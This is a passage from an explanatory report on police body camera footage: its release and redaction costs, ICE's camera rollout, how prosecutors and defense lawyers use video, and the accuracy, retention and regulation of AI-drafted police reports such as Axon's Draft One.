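Police commonly estimate that each hour of video takes one to two hours to redact. At that rate, footage of an hour-long standoff from a dozen officers' cameras would take 12 to 24 hours to redact, or $600 to $1,200 in labor at an assumed $50 an hour. A charge of nearly $16,000 therefore implies a huge amount of footage or a very slow process.

States disagree about who should pay for preparing footage for release. In 2020 the California Supreme Court ruled that the city of Hayward couldn't charge a lawyers' group for the time it spent editing body camera footage of a protest. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine signed a law in January 2025 letting police charge up to $75 per hour of video, capped at $750 per request. DeWine argued that police shouldn't have to divert resources from the street to redact videos.

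Ohio's cap would rule out a bill like Hillsborough County's, but $750 is still a lot for a family or a small news outlet. Charging each requester for video of a killing also makes little sense, because most of the cost is in the first redaction, and the police can then post the video for everyone at almost no extra cost. A fee is easier to defend when someone requests video of hundreds of routine arrests, because the public gains less and the work grows with each video.

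### Federal immigration agents

State release laws don't bind federal agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which makes most immigration arrests, had few body cameras at the start of 2026. That January, federal officers killed two US citizens in Minneapolis during an immigration crackdown. An ICE officer shot Renée Good in her SUV, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers shot Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse.

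Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, promised a camera to every homeland security officer in Minneapolis. She also pledged to expand the program nationwide "as funding is available" (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026, *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty*). ICE was already expected to have cameras throughout the agency by September 2025, according to a 2024 government report. But officials told Congress in February 2026 that ICE had 3,000 cameras for 13,000 officers (NPR, 2026, *ICE says it has enough body cameras now*). Congress then provided $20 million specifically for cameras, but lawmakers couldn't agree on a requirement to buy or use them.

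By July, fewer than a third of ICE officers had cameras, as the agency's acting head, David Venturella, told a member of Congress. That month ICE officers killed Lorenzo Salgado Araujo in Houston and, within days, Johan Sebastián Durán Guerrero in Maine. The officers wore no cameras in either case. The Department of Homeland Security responded by requiring at least one camera on every arrest team, according to CBS News' *Every ICE arrest team will now have an agent*.

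The rollout then sped up. All ICE offices had received cameras by August 5, and on September 1 the agency said it had enough for every officer. It still missed its target of equipping everyone in the field by the end of September because it hadn't finished the training. That month, a new recruit in Austin shot a Venezuelan man without using the camera ICE had issued to him, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues directive on body-worn cameras for enforcement activities*. ICE then emailed its officers a reminder that they must switch their cameras on.

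A reminder to record may not be enough. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officers didn't know whether to record vehicle searches or the transport of detainees. Staff in one office had finished their training but were so unsure of the rules that they hadn't started using the cameras. ABC News' *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate* (2026) reports that the auditors proposed cameras that switch on automatically, for instance when an officer draws a weapon. The department refused in October, saying that such cameras might record informants or victims without authorization.

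The concern is reasonable for planned work with informants, but the auditors were thinking mainly of unexpected incidents unrelated to sensitive operations. An officer who has just drawn a gun is also especially likely to forget to turn on the camera. The department could have tried having cameras activate automatically only when officers drew weapons, and protected any informants when deciding what footage to release.

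ICE gives itself more freedom over the release of footage than most states give their police. Its policy dates from February 2025, before the Minneapolis killings. After a death or serious injury, a committee of senior officials and lawyers reviews the footage and recommends whether to publish it promptly, which can mean within 72 hours. Foley (2026) reports in *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency’s 'best interests'* that prompt release requires a finding that it is "in the best interests of the agency". The director can also block a release or delay it indefinitely in "specific and compelling circumstances", which the policy doesn't define.

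Venturella objected that this coverage confused the rule for fast release with ICE's broader authority to publish footage, and said that the limits protect privacy and investigations. He has a point about the scope of the "best interests" test, which Stanley, for example, treats as governing every release of footage of a death or serious injury. But officials' accounts shape public opinion in the first days after a shooting, and during those days the test is whether publication helps the agency. A director who can delay release indefinitely can also withhold footage permanently.

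The Pretti case shows why releasing footage matters even when officers record. NPR reports that footage from CBP officers' cameras contradicted the administration's initial account of his death. More than six months later, the government still hadn't published it. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers that the footage was part of an investigation and would come out "when it's appropriate", according to ABC News' *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026).

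On October 8, 2026, ICE officers shot Oscar Belgal in the neck in upper Manhattan, where he had been in a car with his five-year-old son. The New York police released their own video the next day. *NYPD rushed man shot by ICE to hospital in police SUV* (Feuerherd, 2026) describes the video, in which city officers find Belgal handcuffed and bleeding, decide not to wait any longer for an ambulance, and drive him to a hospital. The video showed officers trying to save a man's life, and the department released it far faster than the full Richards footage, which took almost two years and a lawsuit. But the police cameras hadn't captured the shooting itself, and *NYPD Releases ICE Shooting Bodycam Footage* (Wang, 2026) reported growing calls for ICE to publish its own recording.

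## Whether footage is used more against civilians than officers

Police routinely share body camera footage with prosecutors but rarely with the public. Critics such as Malkia Cyril warned early on that the cameras would be used to watch the community rather than the police. In a 2016 survey, almost every prosecutor's office with access to footage had used it against civilians, and fewer than one in ten had used it against an officer. This gap seems to support the critics' warning, but it doesn't show that prosecutors go easier on officers. Later research also suggests that cameras have kept some defendants out of prison.

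### The prosecutors' survey

In *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts*, Merola, Lum and colleagues (2016) of George Mason University surveyed a random sample of 1,000 state prosecutors' offices, plus five added to cover some missing states and big cities. They mailed the first questionnaires in March 2016 and had 321 replies by the end of July, a response rate of 31.9 percent. The offices that replied resembled the others in population, caseload and budget, but offices with strong views on cameras may still have been more likely to reply.

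About 64 percent of the offices worked with at least one police agency that had cameras. Of those offices, 92.6 percent had used footage to prosecute a private citizen, and 8.3 percent, or roughly 17 offices, had used it to prosecute a police officer. Techdirt's *Prosecutors Benefiting Most From Police Body Cameras* (2017) cited the survey in arguing that the cameras' success in court had "everything to do with locking people up".

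Merola and her coauthors warned against comparing the two percentages directly, because prosecutors charge far more civilians than officers each year. The survey also counted offices rather than cases, so an office that had used footage against thousands of civilians counted the same as one that had used it against a single officer. Nearly a fifth of the offices working with footage had been doing so for less than a month, which left them little time to come across a case against an officer.

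### How the gap could arise without bias

Prosecutors with no bias could still produce survey results close to the real ones. Suppose that 100 counties have police cameras, and that in one year the cameras record 100,000 civilians and 20 officers committing crimes that prosecutors could prove. Prosecutors use the footage to charge 40 percent of each group, which comes to 40,000 civilians, or about 400 per county, and 8 officers. If the 8 officers work in different counties, a survey will find that all 100 prosecutors' offices have used footage against civilians and 8 have used it against an officer.

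Now suppose that the cameras recorded 200 officers committing crimes, and prosecutors still charged only 8.

| | Equal treatment | Leniency toward officers |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians recorded committing crimes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Civilians charged using footage | 40,000 (40%) | 40,000 (40%) |
| Officers recorded committing crimes | 20 | 200 |
| Officers charged using footage | 8 (40%) | 8 (4%) |
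| Offices that have used footage against an officer | 8 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

In the second case, a civilian caught on camera is ten times as likely to face charges as an officer, but the survey results are identical, so they can't show whether prosecutors are fair or very lenient.

To find out whether footage is used more against civilians than officers, researchers would have to compare the share of recorded crimes that lead to charges for each group. Independent reviewers could watch a random sample of footage, count the apparent assaults by each group, and check how many ended in a prosecution. They would need to agree on what counts as a crime, since the law lets officers use force that would be an assault if a civilian used it. Nobody seems to have done this. New York's court monitor reviews a sample of stops, but it checks whether the stops were lawful, not whether prosecutors acted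 on them.

Even that study would miss crimes that no camera caught, and the way police make recordings probably favors officers. The officer usually decides when to start the camera. An officer who has been assaulted has good reason to label the video and send it to a prosecutor, while a video of an officer assaulting someone may go unwatched unless that person complains. The camera also points away from the officer. Merola and colleagues describe experiments in which mock jurors were more likely to judge a confession voluntary when the video showed it from the officer's perspective than from a neutral one. Body cameras always film from the officer's perspective, but no one had yet tested whether they have the same effect.

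### What footage does to criminal cases

In the George Mason survey, 63 percent of chief prosecutors thought footage would help the prosecution more than the defense, and 58 percent thought it would raise conviction rates. Many were guessing, since more than a third of the offices had no local police with cameras.

Lawyers who worked with footage gave a more balanced picture. In *The Evidentiary Value of Body-Worn Camera Footage*, McCluskey, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked prosecutors and public defenders parallel questions in Monroe County, New York, San Diego County, California, and Travis County, Texas. The two groups agreed more than they differed. Both found that footage gave them extra evidence for preparing cases but took extra time to watch. Public defenders would probably have noticed if footage helped only the prosecution, but they can find a video useful even when it doesn't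 help the client's case, for instance because it persuades the client to accept a plea deal.

Prosecutors can also make little use of the footage they have. Petersen, Papy and colleagues surveyed state prosecutors in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 2019 for *The usage and utility of body-worn camera footage in courts*. Slow transfers from the police seemed to make footage less useful for deciding whether to file charges. When video arrives late, the prosecutor has to make that decision from the officer's written report. Poor picture or sound quality limited the footage's value at several stages of a case. Prosecutors who found footage less useful also used it less in court.

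*The prosecutor's cut* (Petersen, Galvin and colleagues, 2026) compared cases with and without footage among 29,923 Baltimore prosecutions from 2016 to 2022, weighting them so that the two groups had similar measured characteristics. Footage affected how often prosecutors dropped charges and how often defendants pleaded guilty. It also shortened cases and changed the prison sentences that followed guilty pleas. The effects were strongest for burglaries, domestic cases, crimes against police officers and arrests in which an officer saw the offense, according to the American Society of Criminology's *Evidence From Body-Worn Cameras Has Significant Effects On Prosecutorial Decision Making, Outcomes* (2026).

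The Baltimore researchers knew whether footage existed but not whether a prosecutor had watched it. Cases without footage are also hard to use as a comparison group once cameras become common. Merola and colleagues cite a study of partner violence in which arrests, charges and guilty verdicts fell after cameras arrived, but only in cases without footage. Prosecutors or jurors may have come to expect a video and to doubt any case that lacked one. If so, cases with footage could do better in court than cases without it even though the footage did not strengthen them.

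Other studies have found mixed effects on court outcomes. *Time Saver or Time Sapper?* reports a marginal rise in referrals for prosecution and in guilty decisions after cameras arrived, but this is a before-and-after comparison. In a randomized trial of 22 police units with cameras and 17 without, charges of domestic violence and of crimes against officers more often ended in convictions or similar outcomes when the unit had cameras. Not all of these results held up once the researchers accounted for the grouping of charges within units. In Tempe, Arizona, a study of more than 50,000 misdemeanor cases found that defendants in traffic cases and in cases of crimes against people were less likely to be found guilty if there was footage. Washington's trial detected no effect on court outcomes.

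The evidence does not show that footage generally makes convictions more likely. It may do so in domestic violence cases, probably because video records the victim's injuries, as well as statements the victim may later be unwilling to repeat in court. Footage used against a civilian in these cases also protects the victim, who is a civilian too.

### When the defense gets the video

Defense lawyers usually get footage from the prosecution through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so the police and prosecutors can see it first. How much the defense gets, and how early, depends on state law. Texas has required prosecutors since 2013 to disclose nearly all relevant evidence. Rutherford's *Texas Court of Criminal Appeals Announces Prosecution's Duty to Provide Discoverable Evidence* explains that the state's highest criminal court has since held that this duty covers evidence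 the police have, even if the prosecutor doesn't know about it. Virginia was far more restrictive. The Appeal's *Beyond unhelpful* reports that lawmakers there delayed a reform of discovery rules unchanged since 1972, partly because prosecutors said they were already struggling with the growth in camera footage.

A right to footage is useless if the police have deleted it. The Dallas County District Attorney's Office (2023) wrote to defense attorneys about videos from 2016 to 2021 that the Dallas police had categorized correctly but that their system had deleted when the assigned retention periods ended. The videos came from criminal cases, where both sides have the strongest claim to the evidence.

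More commonly, defense lawyers struggle to find time to watch the footage. Wisconsin's public defenders tracked the video they received in 1,045 Milwaukee cases between December 2019 and August 2020. The average case came with 12 videos totaling almost four hours, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Video Evidence Server Storage and Workload Staffing (Public Defender)* (2021). Some of the videos came from squad cars and other cameras. Even a brief encounter can produce hours of video, because each officer's camera records it separately.

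The public defender's office estimated that a trial attorney might have to review more than 529 hours of video a year, over a quarter of a full-time job. That estimate may be low. State law sets a minimum caseload of 184.5 felonies a year for an attorney who handles only felonies, and the felony cases in the Milwaukee sample averaged 4.37 hours of video. If every case had that much, the total would be about 800 hours. The attorney also has to go through the video with the client, who may be in jail.

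Public defenders elsewhere have had the same difficulty. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the workload was driving lawyers out of some Virginia public defender offices and delaying cases. A New Orleans lawyer quoted in LAist's *New Orleans Police Use of Body Cameras Brings Benefits and New Burdens* admitted to sometimes fast-forwarding through footage, then realizing on a second or third viewing that "I missed something significant."

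Defense lawyers sometimes never open the prosecution's evidence. *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases* (Braun, Wright and Turner, 2025) used access records from an online evidence platform for 64,413 felony cases in four unnamed Texas counties. The defense had almost no other way to get the prosecution's evidence. Depending on the county, defense lawyers opened none of the files in 4 to 27 percent of cases. In the county with the highest rate, they opened none in 32 percent of drug cases but only 4 percent of homicide cases.

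Lawyers were less likely to open video than any other type of file. The researchers' model, using records for individual files from one county, implies that a court-appointed lawyer in a 2018 robbery case with a single file had about a 19 percent chance of opening it if it was a video, compared with 85 percent if it was an image. The share of that county's cases with at least one video rose from 14 percent in 2018 to 68 percent in 2020. These figures include home security recordings and other video. The opening rates probably overstate how much lawyers watched, because a file counts as opened even if the lawyer closes it straight away.

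Defense attorneys sometimes have good reasons to skip a video. Several cameras may show the same thing, and a client in jail may want to accept an offer that brings immediate release. But the more than three dozen Texas defense attorneys Turner and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Neglected Discovery* also blamed low pay, high caseloads, weak technical skills and sometimes a lack of diligence. Pay may matter a good deal. The county with the lowest rate of unopened cases paid its appointed lawyers by the hour, while the other three usually paid a fixed fee per case, which gives a lawyer no extra money for watching four hours of video. But one of those three had almost as low a rate, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

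A defense lawyer may not watch footage that would help the defendant. In that case, whether the footage helps depends largely on what the prosecutor does with it.

### Prosecutors who learned to doubt police reports

The best evidence that cameras can help defendants comes from a North Carolina study, *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026). It starts from the fact that prosecutors usually learn about an arrest from the officer's report. If the report exaggerates what a Black suspect did, a prosecutor who believes it will carry the exaggeration into the charges and the sentence. Footage gives the prosecutor a second account to check the report against.

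The state's counties adopted cameras at different times from 2014 onward. To estimate the cameras' effect, the researchers compared each adopting county with counties that had not yet adopted cameras or never did, over the five years before and after adoption. They counted new sentences of at least six months per head of population, so the results cover everyone, including people the police decided not to arrest. The table converts their estimates to sentences per 100,000 residents a year. The average rates are approximate because they are calculated back from the percentages.

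| | Average rate | Change with cameras | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 276 | −29 | −10.5% |
| White residents | 57 | +1 | +2% |
| Gap between them | 219 | −30 | −14% |

The 14 percent and 10.5 percent figures come from the same analysis, in which cameras reduced the Black incarceration rate by 10.5 percent and the racial gap by 14 percent. The white rate hardly moved, so the gap fell by about as much as the Black rate, and that drop is a larger percentage of the gap because the gap is smaller. Harrington and Shaffer lead with the 10.5 percent figure in another version of the paper, and the Cato Institute has reported it too. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95 percent interval for the fall in the gap runs from about 4 to 24 percent.

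The usual risk with a staggered rollout is that something else changed at the same time. City council minutes suggest that money for data storage, more than local politics, determined when cameras arrived, and that more than two years usually passed between the first discussion and the rollout. Trends before adoption were similar. The results also held without the counties that had recently elected a new sheriff or adopted other police reforms. Changes in local prosecution policy could still explain part of the effect, but only if they coincided with the arrival of cameras in many counties.

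Arrests of Black people fell by about 7 percent, a decline of borderline statistical significance. Almost all of the decline was in arrests for minor offenses that seldom lead to prison, so changes in arrests explain only about a sixth of the fall in Black incarceration. The rest came from changes in charging, dismissals and sentencing after arrest.

Interviews with fourteen prosecutors and three judges suggest that footage can help defendants by contradicting an officer's account. One prosecutor described an officer who justified a stop by reporting "furtive movements", when the video showed a man just sitting there. A judge recalled an officer accusing a driver of weaving when the driver seemed only to be following a bend in the road. Footage can also hurt defendants by showing a confession or a drunk driver falling over. In a third version of the paper, Harrington and Shaffer quote a prosecutor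 who said that public defenders can now show such a video to a client in denial. A judge told them that prosecutors and defense lawyers watch the footage in every case where it exists, which is hard to reconcile with the Texas records. Practice may differ between the states, but the researchers interviewed no defense lawyers.

### How much of the effect came from learning

A video can change a prosecutor's mind about one case, and a prosecutor who has watched many may also read every police report differently. To separate these effects, Harrington and Shaffer surveyed 203 North Carolina prosecutors in 2020 and linked the survey to court records of 505,787 cases. On average, the prosecutors said they felt certain about what a defendant had done in 58 percent of cases after reading only the police report.

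They then compared prosecutors who had worked with footage for different lengths of time. Greensboro adopted cameras in 2014 and Raleigh in 2018. A Greensboro prosecutor hired in 2014 therefore had two more years of both experience and footage than a colleague hired in 2016. In Raleigh, two prosecutors hired in those years would differ only in experience. Subtracting the Raleigh difference from the Greensboro difference gives an estimate of the extra footage's effect.

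Each additional year of exposure to footage reduced the share of cases in which prosecutors felt certain by 4.5 percentage points, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. Each year also raised by 4.4 percentage points the share of racial disparities that prosecutors attributed to people seeing the same conduct as more serious when the defendant is Black. Prosecutors with more past exposure had smaller racial gaps in their own cases, even compared with colleagues who had the same access to footage at the time.

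From these results, Harrington and Shaffer calculate that learning accounts for about a quarter of the cameras' effect on the racial gap. This is the least certain number in the study. One way of calculating it assumes that prosecutors' beliefs cause the disparities in their cases, which the researchers call a strong or perhaps "heroic" assumption. Only 39 percent of the prosecutors they approached took part, and most had already worked with footage before they answered. The conference version of the paper also contains a separate estimate, that cameras explain more than a quarter of the decline in Black incarceration in North Carolina during the 2010s.

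Another result supports the general account. Before cameras, the overall racial gap in incarceration was 3.1 percentage points, and the gap was about 1.5 points wider among prosecutors who always trusted police reports than among those who always questioned them. After cameras arrived, trust no longer made a difference. It had mattered mainly in drug, weapons and public order cases, where the officer is often the only witness, and not in violent or property crimes, where a victim can give another account. If trusting prosecutors had simply been harsher on Black defendants, the wider gap should have appeared in every kind of case.

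An earlier study, Bollman's 2021 working paper on Virginia, seems to conflict with this finding. It found that cameras reduced minor arrests but had little effect on convictions or incarceration among people who were arrested. Harrington and Shaffer reply that studying only people who were arrested can hide a fall in incarceration. Suppose police arrest 100 people and 10 go to prison. If cameras prevent 20 minor arrests and 2 of the prison sentences, 8 of 80 people go to prison, and the rate is still 10 percent. The North Carolina figures support this reply. Incarceration fell by 10.5 percent and arrests by 7 percent, so prison sentences per arrest fell by only about 4 percent, which a study of people already arrested could easily miss.

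The Tempe study found no reduction in racial disparities for any outcome, but it too covered only people who had been charged, in this case with misdemeanors. The North Carolina result is good evidence that cameras can reduce the harm done by inaccurate police reports. Researchers still need to show that this happens in other states, especially where footage reaches prosecutors late.

### What "used against" can mean

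Prosecutors use footage in far more cases against civilians than against officers. This would be true even if they were scrupulously fair, because they prosecute so many more civilians. The difference in case counts is therefore weak evidence of whether the cameras failed.

Nobody knows whether civilians are more likely than officers to be prosecuted after a recorded crime. This comparison matters most for holding officers accountable, and making it would require giving independent reviewers access to footage that police and prosecutors had not already selected. Chicago's complaint records provide evidence about discipline but not about prosecution.

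The North Carolina study is encouraging about the net effect on defendants. Footage can appear in nearly every prosecution of a civilian and still reduce the number of civilians who go to prison, because written records make some defendants' conduct look worse than the footage shows it was.

Footage can help a defendant without any consequence for the officer. A North Carolina prosecutor who sees from the video that an officer had no legal grounds for a stop "fills out a dismissal and is done with it." The defendant goes free, but the officer's superiors may never hear why. Another prosecutor gives officers some feedback, advising them to put everything in their reports because it will come out eventually.

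## Police reports written by AI from camera audio

Footage helped defendants in North Carolina because prosecutors could check officers' written reports against it. Some US police departments now have AI write the first draft of such reports from the camera's audio. Any mistake in the draft becomes part of the officer's official account once the officer signs it. Officers also rely on these reports when they testify months or years later, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the science policy group FAS.

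One such product, Draft One, comes from Axon, the world's largest maker of body cameras. Axon designed it not to keep the AI's draft once the officer had finished with it. A California law has since forced Axon to change this, but outsiders still have no automatic right to see the draft.

### From recording to signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer chooses one or more recordings, enters the incident type, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length of about 200 to 800 words. The software then suggests details that might be missing, and the officer can type or dictate notes in reply.

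A language model combines the transcript and the notes into a narrative, normally written in the first person as the officer. It leaves bracketed blanks where it lacks information. The officer fills these in, makes any corrections, and signs a statement that the report matches the officer's recollection. The default wording adds that the officer is "willing to testify to the accuracy of this report." The text then goes into the department's records system.

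Departments that use Draft One can turn on safeguards against officers signing reports without reading them carefully. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Neither guarantees a careful reading, since an officer can spot the absurd sentences by skimming, and moving words around counts as changing them. By default, Draft One does not write reports on felonies or arrests, but departments can lift that restriction.

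The model drafts from the transcript, not the video, so a shove that nobody mentions won't appear in the draft. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them. Mike Collier, the assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, says this makes reports more accurate, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). It probably does help with details like a street address. But if an officer says "he's reaching for something", that claim also goes into the transcript, and the model can't check it against the video.

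Transcripts are also least reliable in chaotic scenes, when accuracy matters most. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested the speech recognition tool Whisper on police footage. It did well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed key details when scenes were chaotic. Axon's transcription may perform differently, but it has to work with the same kind of noise. In Heber City, Utah, an AI report described an officer turning into a frog after the audio picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). A plausible error would be much harder to spot than that one.

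### Who wrote the false sentence?

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the product kept neither the first draft nor any later version. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained.

Suppose police question a man called Daniel Ortiz after a fight outside a bar. The signed report says that Ortiz admitted pushing the other man. On the recording, an officer describes what a witness saw, and Ortiz mutters "yeah" a few times to show he is listening. His lawyer can use the recording to challenge the sentence, but the recording doesn't show how the sentence got into the report.

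| Origin of the false sentence | Is it in the first draft? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software treated "yeah" as an admission | Yes | The officer missed an error that may recur in other reports |
| The officer put it in the notes before the draft | Yes | The officer was mistaken or lied |
| The officer added it while editing | No | The officer was mistaken or lied |

Without the draft, nobody can tell these cases apart, and an officer who lied can blame the software. The officer who signed the report is responsible in all three, but a department would punish a lie far more severely than a careless reading. Ortiz's lawyer would also want to know whether the officer lied, because a lie would cast doubt on the rest of the officer's testimony.

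A saved draft would identify the third case. It wouldn't always distinguish the first from the second, because Axon doesn't store the officer's notes. The audit trail records only whether the officer provided any.

### Why Axon didn't keep the draft

An Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion that the company didn't store the original draft "by design". He said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Defense lawyers can ask for a stored draft, so Axon was protecting its customers from having to hand one over.

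Another Axon official argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version of a report. That is a reasonable defense of deleting an officer's own drafts, but the first text from Draft One comes from a company's software. Keeping that text is the simplest way to find out how often the software makes mistakes and whether officers correct them.

Axon also says that officers must fill in the blanks, supervisors review the finished report, and the audit trail records AI use. After EFF's investigation, the company said it would keep working with police, prosecutors, defense attorneys and community advocates on the product, "including changes as laws evolve", according to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*.

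Police departments had trouble finding out how officers used the software. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of reports written with it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because each report carried a disclosure that staff could search for. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request, an Axon representative wrote that the company tracked these reports internally, and sent them the data.

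Axon was also studying how officers edited their drafts. In a June 2025 notice, it told departments that they could withdraw from the study at any time, but that it would keep de-identified findings indefinitely (Axon, 2025). Axon could therefore learn things about how the software was used that the police chief, the defendant and the public could not.

### What California and Utah require

Utah was the first state to regulate AI-written police reports, with a law that took effect in May 2025. California's governor signed SB 524 that October, as Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI written police reports spur states regulate emerging practice* reported. The table uses the text of the two laws, from AGORA's *California SB 524* and the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

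| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report "fully or in part" | A disclaimer that the report contains AI content |
| Officer's certification | The facts are "true and correct" | The author has "read and reviewed" the report for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Keep it as long as the final report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Record who used the AI and which footage it used | No requirement |
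| Permitted tools and uses | Not specified | Each agency must set them out in a policy |
| Vendor's use of police data | Limited, with exceptions | Not covered |

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*. It bars vendors from selling or sharing the data but lets them access it for purposes including "system refinement", a term that could cover many uses.

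Public defenders supported the bill. "Too often, police narratives become the default truth," their association's director, Kate Chatfield, said in a press release from the California Senate. EFF (2025) expected the saved draft to let judges, defense attorneys and auditors see which parts the officer had written. But the law requires the police only to keep the draft and gives none of these people a right to see it. A defendant has to get it through discovery, and a journalist has to request it under open-records law, whose exemptions have kept so much footage private.

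The law also provides that an AI draft "shall not constitute an officer’s statement". This is fair to officers, who shouldn't have to answer for sentences they deleted. It might also let prosecutors argue that they can withhold the draft when the rules require them to disclose witnesses' statements.

Utah's legislators considered going further in 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made each agency publish which AI safeguards it used and which ones its officers could turn off. The public could then have seen, for instance, whether a department had lifted the block on felony reports. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House killed it in March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's record.

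The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative written with AI. Daily Press reported in October 2026 that Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, had warned police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardize cases and said she was working on a policy.

### The draft that Axon now saves

The 2025 version of Draft One couldn't comply with California's law, as EFF had pointed out. Axon responded with a setting called "Retain original drafts". The May 2026 guide gives full instructions for it, although it still describes the planned December 2025 release as upcoming.

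The setting saves the AI's text before the officer edits it, but not the versions between that draft and the signed report. Comparing the two still shows what the officer changed overall. The audit trail also records when someone downloads or deletes a saved draft. The guide describes a report that lists Draft One use across a whole department. In 2025, EFF hadn't found a way to produce such a report.

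The setting is off by default because, Axon says, departments need time to update their record-keeping policies. But a department in a state with no such law has little incentive to turn it on, because doing so creates the "disclosure headaches" the original design avoided. The setting is available only in the United States.

Departments can choose to delete a draft along with the footage it came from. This could break the law in California, since a report may be kept longer than the video. Axon warns departments not to use the option if they must keep reports for longer. Its guide doesn't make clear which version is kept if an officer rejects one draft, adds details and generates another. California's law defines the first draft as the "initial" one, so police may have to keep the rejected version.

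### Whether the reports are faster or better

Axon has advertised Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82 percent. Officers estimated that figure themselves, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. The software made no significant difference to that time, either in the trial or in a second analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year.

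Reports in Manchester had previously taken 55 minutes on average, so an 82 percent cut would have saved 45 minutes. The researchers planned the trial to detect a saving of 10 minutes, so they would almost certainly have noticed one of 45. They could have missed a saving of a few minutes, partly because their planning calculation treated reports by the same officer as independent. Officers' impressions were more favorable, with 48 percent of those who had used the software saying in a survey after the trial that they thought it saved them time.

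Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant time savings in a three-month trial, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*. Officers had to add the visual details that the software missed. Cushing, Maass and Masnick report in *draft one* that Manchester and Anchorage both stopped using Draft One.

Police in Hertfordshire, England, tried a different tool that turned interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the tool invented content and produced text that was harder to read than officers' own. The tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

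Officers using another drafting system, however, estimated that it saved them 22 minutes a report, or 42 percent, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025). In a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, experts rated those written with the system higher on terminology, at 4.20 against 3.97. But the system's developers ran this evaluation, and the time savings were again self-reported.

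In the best study of quality, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from a randomized trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, to 92 police supervisors without revealing which were which. The supervisors' ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly, but they rated the AI reports less accurate. Adams told the ACLU that the gap was large enough to move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

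This result is suggestive but not conclusive. Accuracy was one of six measures, and if the software made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time. All six estimates pointed the same way, which is less likely to happen by chance, but the same people gave all the ratings, so the estimates may not be independent. The study also measured how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors rather than counting errors against the footage.

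The supervisors in the study identified the AI reports no better than chance. They judged those reports less accurate than the others but approved both at the same rate, about 22 percent. Axon relies on supervisors to catch what officers miss, yet in New York supervisors approved nearly every stop they reviewed, even with video available.

A newer Axon product, Form One, fills in standard fields such as names and addresses. After seven months of testing, officers in Lafayette complained that it got names and license plates wrong, and one wrote that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. Techdirt argues that if Form One gets these basic details wrong, there is little reason to trust Draft One with a whole narrative. That inference is weak, since a model can summarize a conversation well and still mishear a license plate.

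### Software that reviews the footage

AI could also review the footage that nobody has time to watch. Measuring how much goes unwatched requires access logs and a definition of "watched", and the 95 percent figure people sometimes cite means little without them. Supervisors' random checks cover very little of the footage, but officers, prosecutors and defense lawyers watch other videos for their own purposes.

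*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports that 814 officers made 48,281 recordings, totaling 12,212 hours, in a year-long trial in London. London's police then planned to buy about 20,000 cameras, which would produce 300,000 hours of video a year at the same rate.

Software doesn't have to be very accurate to help find misconduct on video. Suppose a department has 100,000 videos, 100 of which show serious misconduct. A tool flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Reviewers then have 2,078 videos to watch, and about one in 26 shows serious misconduct. If they had picked the same number at random, they would have found about two cases instead of 80. The danger is that the department will treat the 20 videos the tool missed as cleared.

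Nobody has shown that current tools are this good at finding misconduct. Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on 27 published recordings from British police cameras, 118 minutes in all. Each system had to list and time events, such as a search or the use of a Taser, and attribute what people said to an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The event score, out of 100, combines the share of real events a system found with the share of its reported events that were correct.

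| System | Event score | Reported events the video didn't support | Speech attributed to the wrong speaker |
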